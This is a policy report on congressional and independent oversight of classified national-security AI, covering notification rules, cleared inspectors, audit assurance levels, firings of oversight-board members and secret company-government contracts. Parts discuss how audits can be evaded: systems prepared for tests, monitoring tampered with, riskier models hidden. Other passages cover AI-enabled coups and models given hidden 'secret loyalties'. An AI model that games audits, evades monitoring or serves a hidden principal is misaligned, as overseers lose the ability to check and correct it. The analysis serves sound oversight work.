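Suppose that at noon on January 2 the military authorizes an autonomous tool to disable computers at a foreign port, and the tool starts work on January 10. It might finish at noon on January 11, or it might keep finding and disabling new computers until noon on May 20.

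| Rule | What starts the clock | Notice if the operation ends January 11 | Notice if it ends May 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly briefing | The end of the quarter | April 1 or later | April 1 or later, covering the work through March |
| 48-hour rule | The operation | By noon on January 13 | By noon on May 22, if the clock starts when the operation ends |
| 72-hour proposal | The authorization | By noon on January 5 | By noon on January 5 |

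The 72-hour proposal gives the earliest notice in both cases. In the long operation, the 48-hour rule could be slower than the quarterly briefing, because the statute sets the deadline at 48 hours "following such operation". The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* (2016), which covers strikes and captures, uses the same words. The Secretary of Defense writes the procedures for cyber notices, so the department makes the initial decision about when the 48 hours begin for a continuous operation. Patel's worry about systems that never stop already applies to this law.

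The 72-hour notice could come after the attack. If the tool had started work on January 3, the committee could have heard about it two days later. The covert action rules would ordinarily require notice before the tool started.

The 48-hour rule also covers only some operations. The target must be a foreign terrorist organization or a country with which the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities. Officials must also rate at least one risk, such as harm to bystanders, political retaliation or unwanted detection, as medium or high, unless the Secretary decides to report the operation anyway. If the port belonged to a country that the United States was openly fighting, this rule would not apply. The committees would still get a 48-hour notice if the tool was an approved cyber weapon, but the duty to report the weapon's use doesn't specifically require officials to explain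 how autonomous it was.

Soon after Congress passed the rule, Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that it would not change oversight of cyber operations that prepare for a conventional attack. Congress rewrote the definition of a sensitive operation in 2021, so the argument applies to an earlier version of the law. Preparatory operations are still a hard case because a tool that quietly maps an enemy's network may not yet have had the kind of effect the law describes.

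Malik and colleagues would amend the quarterly briefing law to require a notice for each deployment. The 48-hour law looks like a better place for the change because it already covers single operations. Congress could keep that deadline and add that, for an autonomous tool, the 48 hours start when an official authorizes its use.

### Could other democracies receive the notice?

Malik and colleagues compared six countries' oversight bodies using the laws that govern each one. They rated each body on five points: access to secrets, power to compel evidence, closed sessions, public findings, and responsibility for AI or cyber operations. Every body except India's has legal access to classified material and can meet in secret.

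Among the committees Malik and colleagues compared, only the American intelligence committees could receive notice of particular operations that were planned or underway, and only for covert action. Australian law excludes particular operations from oversight. French law excludes current operations and the government's instructions about them, which would include the authorization itself. Germany's committee oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units. Malik and colleagues think such limits were part of a political bargain in which legislators got access to secrets in return for staying out of current operations.

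They did the ratings themselves, without a second human coder, and then tested them with a language model. Three separate copies of the model, which had not seen the paper, rated the six bodies on the same five points and on the question about current operations. All three agreed on 30 of the 36 ratings. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.82 overall but only 0.24 for the power to compel evidence.

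The copies matched the human ratings exactly 53 percent of the time and came within one step 94 percent of the time. When they differed, the copies were usually stricter, giving "partial" where the paper gave "yes". On current operations, all three copies rated the United States "yes", Germany "partial" and the other four "no". Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because copies of one model are likely to misread a law in the same way.

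In Britain, the *Oversight of intelligence and security activities* part of the Justice and Security Act generally keeps Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee from examining ongoing operations. But the committee may consider an operational matter if the Prime Minister asks it to or an agency volunteers the information. A July 2025 entry in the committee's *Statements* confirms that it can examine current operations with ministers' agreement and has done so "on numerous occasions".

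Britain's committee could therefore lawfully receive a 72-hour notice if the government chose to send one, but it can't demand one. The finding holds up better as a claim that at most one of the six has a legal right to prompt notice of this kind. That right matters more for oversight than permission to receive notice, because a government is least likely to volunteer information about an operation it expects legislators to criticize. The American result is also somewhat stronger than the paper suggests, because the 48-hour rule gives the defense committees a right to hear about some military cyber operations.

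Australia has changed its law since the version the paper cites. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security's *Role of the Committee* still lists past, current and proposed operations among the things the committee may not review. But the Parliament of Australia's *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill 2025* (2025), now an act, lets the committee ask the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security to inquire into certain operational activities. The committee still wouldn't get the notice, but it could ask someone with access to look into its concerns.

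### The Canadian template

Malik and colleagues recommend a rule based on Canada's for countries that exclude current operations from review, though Canada was not one of the six countries they rated. Under the Parliament of Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (2017), the committee may review any national security activity unless it is an ongoing operation and the responsible minister decides that a review would harm national security. The minister must give the committee reasons and, once the operation ends or the danger passes, tell it that the review may go ahead.

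The proposal would also require the government to send the committee the authorization record within 72 hours. A minister could postpone the committee's review of an operation by giving reasons, but could not withhold the record. This would keep legislators from second-guessing commanders during an attack and prevent the government from later denying that it had authorized one.

Copying the Canadian act unchanged would bring in a second veto that Malik and colleagues do not discuss. A minister may refuse to hand over "special operational information" if providing it would harm national security. The minister must again give reasons, this time to a separate review agency as well, but the act doesn't require the refusal to end when the operation does. The details of an autonomous cyber attack could easily qualify as such information. The new duty would have to explicitly override this power.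 Otherwise, a minister could let the review begin and still withhold the record.

Canada's body is also less independent than an American committee. Its members sit in Parliament, but under the act it is not a committee of Parliament. The government appoints the members on the Prime Minister's recommendation and can remove them.

The committee must publish how often ministers use their vetoes. According to NSICOP's *Reporting requirements for 2024*, ministers blocked no reviews and refused no requests on these grounds that year, and NSICOP's *Reporting requirements for 2023* also records no blocked reviews. Ministers may have been cooperative, or the committee may rarely have asked about current operations. The counts also leave out cases where a department fails to hand over a document without a minister using the veto. In CTV News' *Top secret security committee reports challenges accessing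 information from government*, the committee complains that several departments withheld information for reasons "outside the statutory exceptions".

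## Who could serve as a cleared inspector of classified AI?

A committee that receives a notice about an AI system has only the agency's account of it. A cleared inspector could compare that account with the system's logs and test results. Congress could give this job to a new board, an existing privacy board with an expanded mandate, AI teams at GAO or in inspector general offices, the government's own testers, or agency-funded research centers. The watchdogs among these tend to be short of technical staff, and the testers and research centers depend on the agencies they would inspect.

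### A board for national security AI

Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union set out the most detailed proposal in *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, published by Just Security in 2024. They base it on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a five-member federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. Congress could widen the board's mandate and budget to cover AI, or create a similar new body. Patel offered senators the same two options in *AI Insight Forum* in December 2023.

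PCLOB has already reviewed secret programs, including the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' call records and a program of warrantless surveillance, and its public reports explained how both worked and how effective they were. It did this with very few people. At the end of 2023 the board had 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist, and only the chair among its members worked full time. Its yearly budget was $12.3 million. By comparison, the Justice Department's inspector general had $149 million, for a broader range of work in a single department. Since its creation, PCLOB had issued eight public reports on counterterrorism programs and four follow-up assessments.

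Patel and Toomey would have the new authority cover all AI in national security systems, whether or not the purpose was counterterrorism. Its mandate would include civil rights questions, such as whether a system treats racial groups differently. It would review a system from the decision to deploy it through every later change, and it could recommend that an agency stop using a system if the need for it did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. All members would work full time, for terms of about six years. Each agency would name a senior official to notify the authority of any existing or proposed national security AI system. That duty would be harder to evade than the Senate intelligence bill's duty to report novel uses, because an agency could not leave out a system by claiming its use was not novel.

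PCLOB already has a right of access to agency staff and documents, including classified information, when it finds this necessary for its work. If an office refuses, the board can take the dispute to the head of the agency. It can also ask the Attorney General to subpoena people outside the executive branch, which matters for AI because contractors hold many of the records. Patel and Toomey would have Congress specify that access covers the underlying data, the training and testing processes, and the models. They would also require the oversight body to seek declassification of its reports. PCLOB was criticized, including by one of its own members, for not doing so with its report on XKeyscore, an NSA surveillance program.

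The proposal is better suited to overseeing surveillance than warfare. A board that weighs privacy, civil rights and civil liberties would be equipped to review a model that flags Americans for investigation. It might have less interest in a targeting model that mistakes farm trucks for military ones in another country. PCLOB's mandate doesn't exclude military or foreign programs, but in practice the board has concentrated on intelligence work that seriously affects people in the United States. Congress should therefore add accuracy and harm to foreign civilians to the new mandate. It would also have to decide whether inspectors could review covert action, which PCLOB may not. If Congress copied that exclusion, an agency could keep a model away from the inspectors by using it in a covert action.

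The authority could not shut a system down. An agency could ignore a recommendation to stop, so the recommendation would work only if the public or the committees that control the agency's money acted on it.

### What an inspector would need to see

Suppose a military command uses a model to rank possible targets in drone footage. An inspector would probably start with the paperwork showing what the system was approved to do, who signed the approval, what limits apply and which version is supposed to be running. These records are quick to collect, but they describe the system the command meant to run, which may differ from the one in use.

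The inspector would then want the test results, including the number of errors and the kinds of images that caused them. Sometimes the most useful discovery is that nobody ran a test. Patel describes a 2016 GAO report on the FBI's facial recognition system, which could return up to 50 possible matches for a photo. The FBI had measured how often the system found a person who was in its database, but not how often it picked out the wrong person. The FBI reasoned that there could be no false matches because the system only produced leads for agents to check. GAO replied that this gave an incomplete view of the system's accuracy. The auditors needed persistence and some knowledge of testing to find the gap, but they could have found it without reading the software's code.

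Logs are the best evidence of what happened while a model was in use. If they record each recommendation and the operator's response, an inspector could count how often operators overruled the model and measure how long they took to decide. If operators approved 400 recommendations in a row at four seconds each, they did little real checking. The inspector could then interview them to find out whether they had been too busy, too trusting or under orders to hurry.

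An inspector would need access to a model's training data to judge whether the model had learned from the right examples. The Pentagon's Maven system did badly in snow during early testing. If a model failed that way, an inspector who found almost no winter images in its training data would have a likely explanation. The data could also reveal that some of it had been collected illegally.

Finally, the inspector should be able to run the deployed model on new images. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends test environments in which the audited organization cannot watch or influence the tests. Otherwise, the organization could prepare the system for those tests without fixing its other faults. The inspector must also confirm that the tested model is the deployed one, which auditors can do by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' output.

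A correct finding about one part can lead inspectors to a wrong conclusion about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error." An agency might offer its best-behaved model for inspection while a riskier one runs in another compartment. A technician might loosen a filter after the inspectors leave. A model that behaves well by itself might cause harm once someone connects it to software that can act on its output. They also note that companies make custom versions of their models for particular customers, including government agencies, and that these may have different guardrails. A company's published safety tests may therefore reveal little about the version on a classified network.

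### How much each level of access can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* is about audits of AI companies, but its four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) are also a useful scale for government programs. Each level adds to the access granted at the level below.

| Level | What auditors get | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months; queries to several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
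| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; partial access to the models' internals; samples of logs and training data; interviews across the organization | Careless practice; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; hidden systems |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware |
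| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification; hardware checks; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden systems | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

At AAL-1, inspectors of the targeting model could establish that it confuses certain trucks, but they would have to trust the command's claim that analysts check each recommendation. At AAL-2, they could rerun the command's own tests, read a sample of the logs and ask the analysts. They would still have to assume the sample was typical and nobody was actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they would also notice when the command replaced the model the following spring. AAL-4 is for an organization that might go to great lengths to cheat, and the paper compares it to checking compliance with an arms control treaty.

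The paper mentions security clearances only at AAL-4, because most of what a company keeps from the public is commercially sensitive rather than classified. In a classified program, even the user manual may be secret, so inspectors need clearances even at AAL-1. But a clearance doesn't determine how much they see. An agency could add an inspector with a top secret clearance to a compartment's access list and then show the inspector only a slide presentation, which is less than AAL-1 requires. A law that grants inspectors "access to the program" should therefore name the logs, the test data and the deployed model.

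Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditors could already work at AAL-1, and they expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year. They described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. They estimated, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

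These prices would quickly exhaust a small board's budget. If the Pentagon had about 38 high-risk AI uses, as assumed earlier, inspecting each once at AAL-2 would cost at least $38 million, about three times PCLOB's entire 2023 budget. Secure rooms and cleared staff would probably raise the cost, but it could fall if one inspection covered several uses that share a model.

AAL-2 is still the right target for the most dangerous systems, because it is the lowest level at which inspectors can check a program's practices against its documentation. Inspectors could examine a random sample of the other systems at AAL-1 each year. Findings should also be conditional. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit conclusions lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true, so a favorable report on a targeting model would expire when the command installed a new version.

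### Inspectors general and GAO

Congress has already required each inspector general in the intelligence community to audit the AI efforts of the agencies they oversee. The requirement, in the defense act for fiscal 2023, had a deadline of December 2024. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA’s and FBI’s Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers the FBI and the small intelligence office of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

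The auditors found that neither had completed a report to Congress on its AI efforts that was due on June 21, 2023. Both reports were still listed as incomplete in September 2024, about fifteen months late. The public learned this because an inspector with access checked for the reports and published the finding.

The audit also showed limits on what an inspector general can do. FBI officials said the bureau may be unable to verify whether vendors have built AI into their products, because it doesn't usually get the technical details. An inspector who relied on the FBI's inventory would miss the same products. The DEA office had just one AI tool, which another intelligence agency supplied. The Justice Department's auditors would probably need help from that agency's inspector general or the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community to inspect the tool properly.

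The auditors interviewed officials and read policies, but the audit's account of its methods doesn't mention testing any model. This puts the audit below AAL-1 on technical access. The auditors aren't at fault, since Congress had asked them to assess compliance with the act and identify barriers to *faster* adoption. An inspector general could investigate how often the tools were wrong if Congress asked for that and provided the specialists.

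GAO is more independent because it works for Congress, and the President cannot fire its head. It also has a good record of finding facts that agencies hadn't collected. According to Patel, GAO reported in 2021 that the FBI did not track which outside facial recognition systems its employees used. Two years later, GAO found that almost none of the FBI agents using one such system, Clearview AI, had received training in it.

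GAO's weakness is access to intelligence records, since the President can exempt foreign intelligence work from the lawsuits GAO uses to obtain records. Congress could remove that exemption for AI audits that an intelligence committee requests. Agencies would object to adding people to their access lists, but the committee could limit the number of auditors and the subject of the audit.

### Government testers and research centers

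The government already employs people who test AI on secret networks. The Pentagon has an office that tests systems under realistic conditions, the fiscal 2026 defense act ordered a model assessment team, and the NSA has its AI Security Center. Such testers can have the clearances, secure computers and realistic data that an outside board would spend years acquiring. But they answer to the same leaders as the people who buy and use the models. If the NSA's center found a serious fault in an NSA tool, the agency's director could decide not to tell anyone else.

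Federally funded research centers are further removed from the agencies. Nonprofits such as RAND and MITRE, or universities, run them under long-term agreements with the government. Some have cleared engineers and a long history of evaluating weapons. But they depend on the agencies for money, which gives a center that hopes to renew its agreement a reason to soften its findings. Brundage and colleagues would not accept this arrangement at AAL-3 or above, where the money must come from someone other than the organization under audit. Congress could instead fund GAO or a new board to hire the center.

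| Candidate | Independence | Access | Technical skill | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI board | Outside the agencies, but the President could probably dismiss its members | Whatever Congress writes into the law | None until it hires | Strong if the law makes it seek declassification |
| PCLOB with a wider mandate | The same, with a recent history of dismissals | Good for counterterrorism; the law should name AI data and models | One identified technologist in 2023 | Must publish reports as far as secrecy rules allow |
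| AI teams at inspectors general | Outside the program but inside the agency; some agency heads can stop an inquiry | Broad, but mostly within one agency or department | Strong in auditing; would need AI specialists | Can publish unclassified findings |
| AI team at GAO | Works for Congress | Better at the Pentagon than at intelligence agencies | Experienced in auditing agencies' AI; would need more specialists | Publishes versions without sensitive details |
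| Government testers | Weak | Already work on classified networks | Strong | Weak; their superiors decide |
| Funded research centers | Weak if the inspected agency pays | As much as the agency grants | Strong | Usually limited by the agency |

GAO looks like the best place to start. It is the most independent of the existing bodies, and Congress could correct its main weakness with a short change to the law. GAO could hire a research center for technical work and use the government testers' equipment while writing its own conclusions. A new board would be more useful for continuous inspection and for advising agencies before they deploy a system, but it would take years to set up.

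Congress has little foreign experience to draw on yet. In December 2025, Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an independent body that reviews secret government work, listed its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) as still in progress, without any findings. The finished review could help Congress if it explains what the reviewers asked to see, what they received and how much of it they could understand.

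### The President can dismiss inspectors

In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving a single Republican, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. The Record reported that without a quorum the board could not open or close projects, though staff could continue work the members had already approved. An AI inspector in that position might spend a year finishing a study of a model the agency had already replaced, with no power to examine the new one.

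The other two members sued. A federal district court ruled that their dismissal was illegal because the board's structure and function implied a limit on the President's power that the statute didn't state. On July 1, 2025, the appeals court suspended that ruling until it could decide the appeal, which it thought the government would probably win. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the judges reasoned that the President can generally dismiss officers of this rank unless a statute clearly says otherwise. The D.C. Circuit (2025) also relied on a Supreme Court order in a similar case, which held that letting a dismissed officer keep serving risked more harm than keeping a wrongly dismissed one out.

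The Justice Department repeated the argument about the missing wording in August, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reports that the court then paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member. The case was apparently still undecided on November 13, 2026, when James (2026) urged the court to side with the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

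On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 in *Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the President from firing Federal Trade Commissioners at will, overruling the 1935 precedent that had protected them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the ruling probably reaches other commissions that wield executive power, such as by issuing binding rules, deciding cases or suing in the government's name. The report does not discuss PCLOB.

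A board that only inspects agencies and writes reports does none of those things, so its supporters could argue that *Slaughter* doesn't apply. Relying on that argument would be unwise, because the Court did not define the limits of executive power, and the appeals court, when it weighed the harms, had already found no reason to treat PCLOB's members differently from other dismissed officers. Congress should still write an explicit protection against removal into any new law, since doing so has no drawback and the lack of one has hurt PCLOB's members in court. But it should also design the board to keep working if members are dismissed.

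The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum for independent commissions, so that a President who empties a commission's seats cannot use what is left of it. This works for a regulator, whose power a President may want to use, but it could backfire for an inspection board. A President who wants no inspections could prevent them by dismissing enough members to break the quorum, as happened at PCLOB. The law should instead let any remaining member open an inspection, and let senior career staff do so if no members remain. It could also require the board to send its unfinished files to the intelligence and defense committees whenever it falls below three members.

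Moving the inspectors to an inspector general's office would not solve the problem. In the same month as the PCLOB dismissals, the President also fired more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. GAO is better protected because it belongs to the legislative branch.

### Agencies control the clearances

An agency can obstruct an inspector without firing them. It can take a year to finish a background check, revoke a clearance, or decide that a cleared inspector has no need to know about a particular compartment. Courts seldom intervene. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court treated clearance decisions as a matter for the executive branch, although it left room for Congress to legislate otherwise.

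PCLOB's statute offers a partial remedy because it gives the board access to whatever the board, rather than the inspected agency, finds necessary. Patel and Toomey note that PCLOB has not complained about access in its reports, though they add that oversight bodies usually have to negotiate for it. The board's experience may not carry over to AI, since an agency might hand over a surveillance manual more readily than a working model and its logs.

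Officials may not take away congressional committees' existing access to classified programs. Congress could also give inspectors this protection, so that an agency couldn't remove them from an access list in the middle of an inquiry. The rule would need an exception for an inspector who leaked secrets or came under serious suspicion, and the agency would have to send the committees its reasons in writing within a few days.

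New clearances need different rules. Congress could assign the processing to an agency other than the one under inspection, set a deadline of perhaps 90 days, and require officials to add a designated inspector whenever they create a compartment that uses AI. The inspectors could then publish how many requests for access agencies had refused or delayed, much as Canada's parliamentary committee publishes the number of ministers' vetoes. The figure would rarely reveal anything about a program, but an agency with fifteen refusals in a year would face pressure to explain them.

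### Few experts, many former colleagues

All the candidate organizations would hire from a small pool of technical staff. The Justice Department audit found that the FBI and the DEA's intelligence office had trouble recruiting and keeping such staff. The Pentagon's responsible AI office is also short of people. Someone who can test a frontier model can earn far more at the company that made it, without waiting for a clearance.

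Patel and Toomey would let the authority offer special salary rates, as the Department of Homeland Security planned to do when hiring a 50-person "AI Corps". They would also create a committee of outside technical experts to advise members and staff. The committee would be useful for general questions, such as how to measure false matches, but experts without clearances could not see the results, so the authority would need a few cleared specialists of its own. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor bring in subcontractors for particular subjects. For classified work, GAO or a board could keep a roster of cleared specialists and call on them for a few weeks a year.

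Many people who have both the skills and a clearance got them at an agency or one of its contractors. As inspectors, they may be examining former colleagues or hoping for a job with them later. Patel and Toomey cite this sort of closeness as a reason for wanting an outside authority, because agencies' civil liberties offices have too often become captive to the agency or lost influence with its leaders. The same could happen to an outside inspector who spends three years in a secure room with the program's staff, which is the kind of long engagement AAL-3 calls for.

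Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and the industry, so that they stay independent. They also want a separate body to check the auditors' work and, at AAL-4, several audit teams with no shared dependencies. If a board inspected classified AI, GAO could check its work by redoing a few inspections each year with different people.

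Cooling-off periods would worsen the shortage of experts. A two-year ban on inspecting a former employer might exclude half the people who understand a particular system. Congress could apply the ban strictly to lead inspectors, who choose what to examine and sign the findings. Specialists with recent ties could then work under them if the report disclosed those ties to the committees.

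## How could oversight reach secret work between AI companies and the government?

When a company and an agency adapt an AI model together, an inspector at the agency will find only some of the records. The company knows what data it trained the model on, which safeguards it removed and which version it delivered, while the agency knows whom it used the model on and what it did with the results. Clearances and need-to-know rules keep most people on each side from seeing the other's records, so perhaps only a few managers know the whole project.

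*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published in 2026 by the research group Forethought, says that government contracts often require "zero data retention". This means the company keeps no copy of what officials ask the model or what it answers. The requirement helps secrecy, since a company server full of an agency's questions would attract foreign spies. But without those records, the company cannot tell whether the agency is keeping to the contract.

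Most current reporting duties fall on agencies. An overseer usually has to reach an AI company through its contract or a subpoena, and Congress may not know the contract exists.

### How one contract's terms became public

The public learned about the disputed terms of one classified arrangement because the two sides disagreed openly. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, including Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). By early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were publicly disputing how the military could use the Claude models.

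*Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon believed it needed the most capable models without guardrails to stay ahead of competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that choose whom to kill. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept "all lawful" military uses, according to Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design* (2026). The dispute was still going on in October.

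A company that accepts the Pentagon's terms has much less reason to discuss them. The eight companies that signed the classified agreements in May agreed to "lawful operational use". In *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, calls lawfulness a floor that leaves open whether civil liberties protections and technical safety standards are adequate. It adds that a company's "red lines" need enforceable technical and contractual safeguards. Congress could require agencies to tell the committees which uses every classified AI contract permits and who checks that the agency stays within them, so that the committees don't have to wait for a dispute to find out.

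### Exclusive access and the risk of a coup

Some researchers fear that secret joint work could give a few people dangerous power. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that exclusive access to very advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize control of a democratic country. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and attacking computers. They wrote that seizing power this way would take abilities far beyond those of the systems then available.

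Their argument starts from the many people a coup normally needs. Soldiers and officials can refuse to take part, as some South Korean commanders did in Forethought's example of a 2024 constitutional crisis. A group with exclusive access to advanced AI could manage without many of those people. It could develop autonomous weapons without human engineers who might blow the whistle, or hack into the military's existing drones and robots. Historically, a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

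Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think exclusive access to the most advanced AI could arise without anyone planning a coup. Few organizations can afford to build frontier models, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead of its rivals. An executive or official could then demand sole use of the newest model, citing security or productivity. In a classified program, the need-to-know rule would make that demand sound routine.

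Several steps in this argument are uncertain. The group's lead would have to be large and last long enough to matter, and the group would have to turn its digital abilities into control of physical force. But overseers don't need to determine how likely a coup is, because most of the facts that would expose one would also expose a smaller abuse, such as an official using a secret model to track political opponents.

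Most of the transparency remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* apply to developers, who would share information about what their models can do, how the models are supposed to behave and how the company is using its computing power. Computing power could reveal the most about a secret project, because training a large model uses a great deal of it. An auditor could ask what an unexplained block of computing power was for, even if the project had an innocuous name. Developers would also audit models for "secret loyalties", meaning hidden training that makes a model serve one person while it appears to serve everyone.

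Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also propose that developers give several independent parties access to their most powerful models, so that no small group has exclusive access. But each additional user increases the risk of a leak or theft. Giving a few cleared overseers information about the models carries much less risk, so Congress should start there. Davidson and his coauthors concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their proposed safeguards, but think some, such as limits built into the technology, would be hard for one person to undo.

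### Watching what the government does with the model

Forethought's 2026 proposals focus on what happens after an agency has the model. Agencies would log all their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. GAO would get more capacity to audit national security AI, and whistleblowers in secret programs could more easily talk to Congress. Software would automatically report suspicious AI behavior to an outside body, ideally a congressional committee or a court like the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

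Suppose a model that ranks foreign surveillance targets starts adding the names of American senators. Monitoring software could alert a committee that day, whereas an inspector might find the names a year later. At least one recipient of the alerts would have to be on the compartment's access list. Someone outside the agency should also help write the rules for alerts, or the agency could set them so loosely that nothing counted as suspicious. Because the agency runs the network, the software should send a routine signal every day so that the committee would notice if somebody switched it off.

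Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they "think out loud" and create records automatically. The records are the stronger reason, since a log of the files a model opened is still useful even if the model did some of its reasoning without writing it down.

Forethought also considers a single government-led AI project, perhaps a partnership with private companies. *AI-Enabled Coups* advises against such centralization unless it is needed to reduce other risks. If the government starts such a project anyway, it will probably design it during a crisis and adopt whatever plan is available. Forethought therefore wants someone to prepare a plan in advance. The plan would include a governance board representing several stakeholders, oversight that works under classification rules, mandatory outside audits and an expiration date. It would also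 guarantee access so that no single company controlled the technology.

This sketch doesn't specify who would sit on the board or whether the board could stop anything. If the President could dismiss its members, the board would be weak when it was needed, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's loss of its quorum suggests. As a second check, Congress could give GAO access to the project's compartment and make the project's funding lapse unless GAO had delivered a report to the committees, which would give the project's leaders a reason to let the auditors in.

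### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 created a formal process for the government to examine companies' most powerful AI models in secret (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations. Officials share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

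The tests determine which models count as "covered frontier models". The order gives that decision to the director of the NSA, who must consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director. The threshold is classified too, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

A separate framework governs how companies take part. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. Under the order, the public could wait longer than 30 days, although many accounts describe the period as 30 days before public release.

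All of this is formally voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the order cites no statute that would allow a mandatory system. But on June 12, ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market temporarily. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that other developers will see the export controls as a threat. Its author, Adam Conner, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects to one president holding this power without public rules or court review.

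The order deals with what a model can do. It requires no report to Congress and does not require agencies to tell anyone outside the executive branch how they use the model. That matters because the NSA is both an examiner and a potential user. A model good at finding software flaws would be valuable to an agency that breaks into foreign computers. The order mentions restrictions on "use" during the 30 days but leaves the details to the framework, which the White House has not published. The intelligence committees could and should ask the NSA whether it had used a model in operations before anyone else had it.

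### The reasons for secrecy, and the objections

Officials completed the framework in early August and showed it to invited companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of its contents. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who did. An inspector could use those logs to check whether operators as well as testers had used a model.

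The administration has given few reasons for withholding the framework. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) mentions two defenses, that withholding it serves national security and that the document will keep changing as the technology develops. A White House official told Axios that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" everything unclassified. CyberScoop reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has defended the broader policy as "buying time for our systems to become more secure" and keeping the technology from adversaries.

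These reasons justify some secrecy. A hostile government that had the tests could use them to measure its own models, and a developer that had them could train a model to score just below the threshold. But publishing who conducts the review or how a company can appeal would cause neither problem. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that the tests might need protection, but that he saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The second defense is even weaker, because agencies routinely publish rules and revise them.

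Michelle De Mooy, writing for Tech Policy Press, would judge the framework by five questions: what makes a model covered; how long a review can last and what happens when time runs out; who gets early access and why; what a developer can do about a decision it thinks is wrong; and what the public will hear and when. De Mooy notes that export rules have long stated public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

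Who gets access matters most for the concentration of power. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organizations with early access, chosen by unpublished criteria. Conner describes a hypothetical case in which the administration secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have no reliable way to find out if it did.

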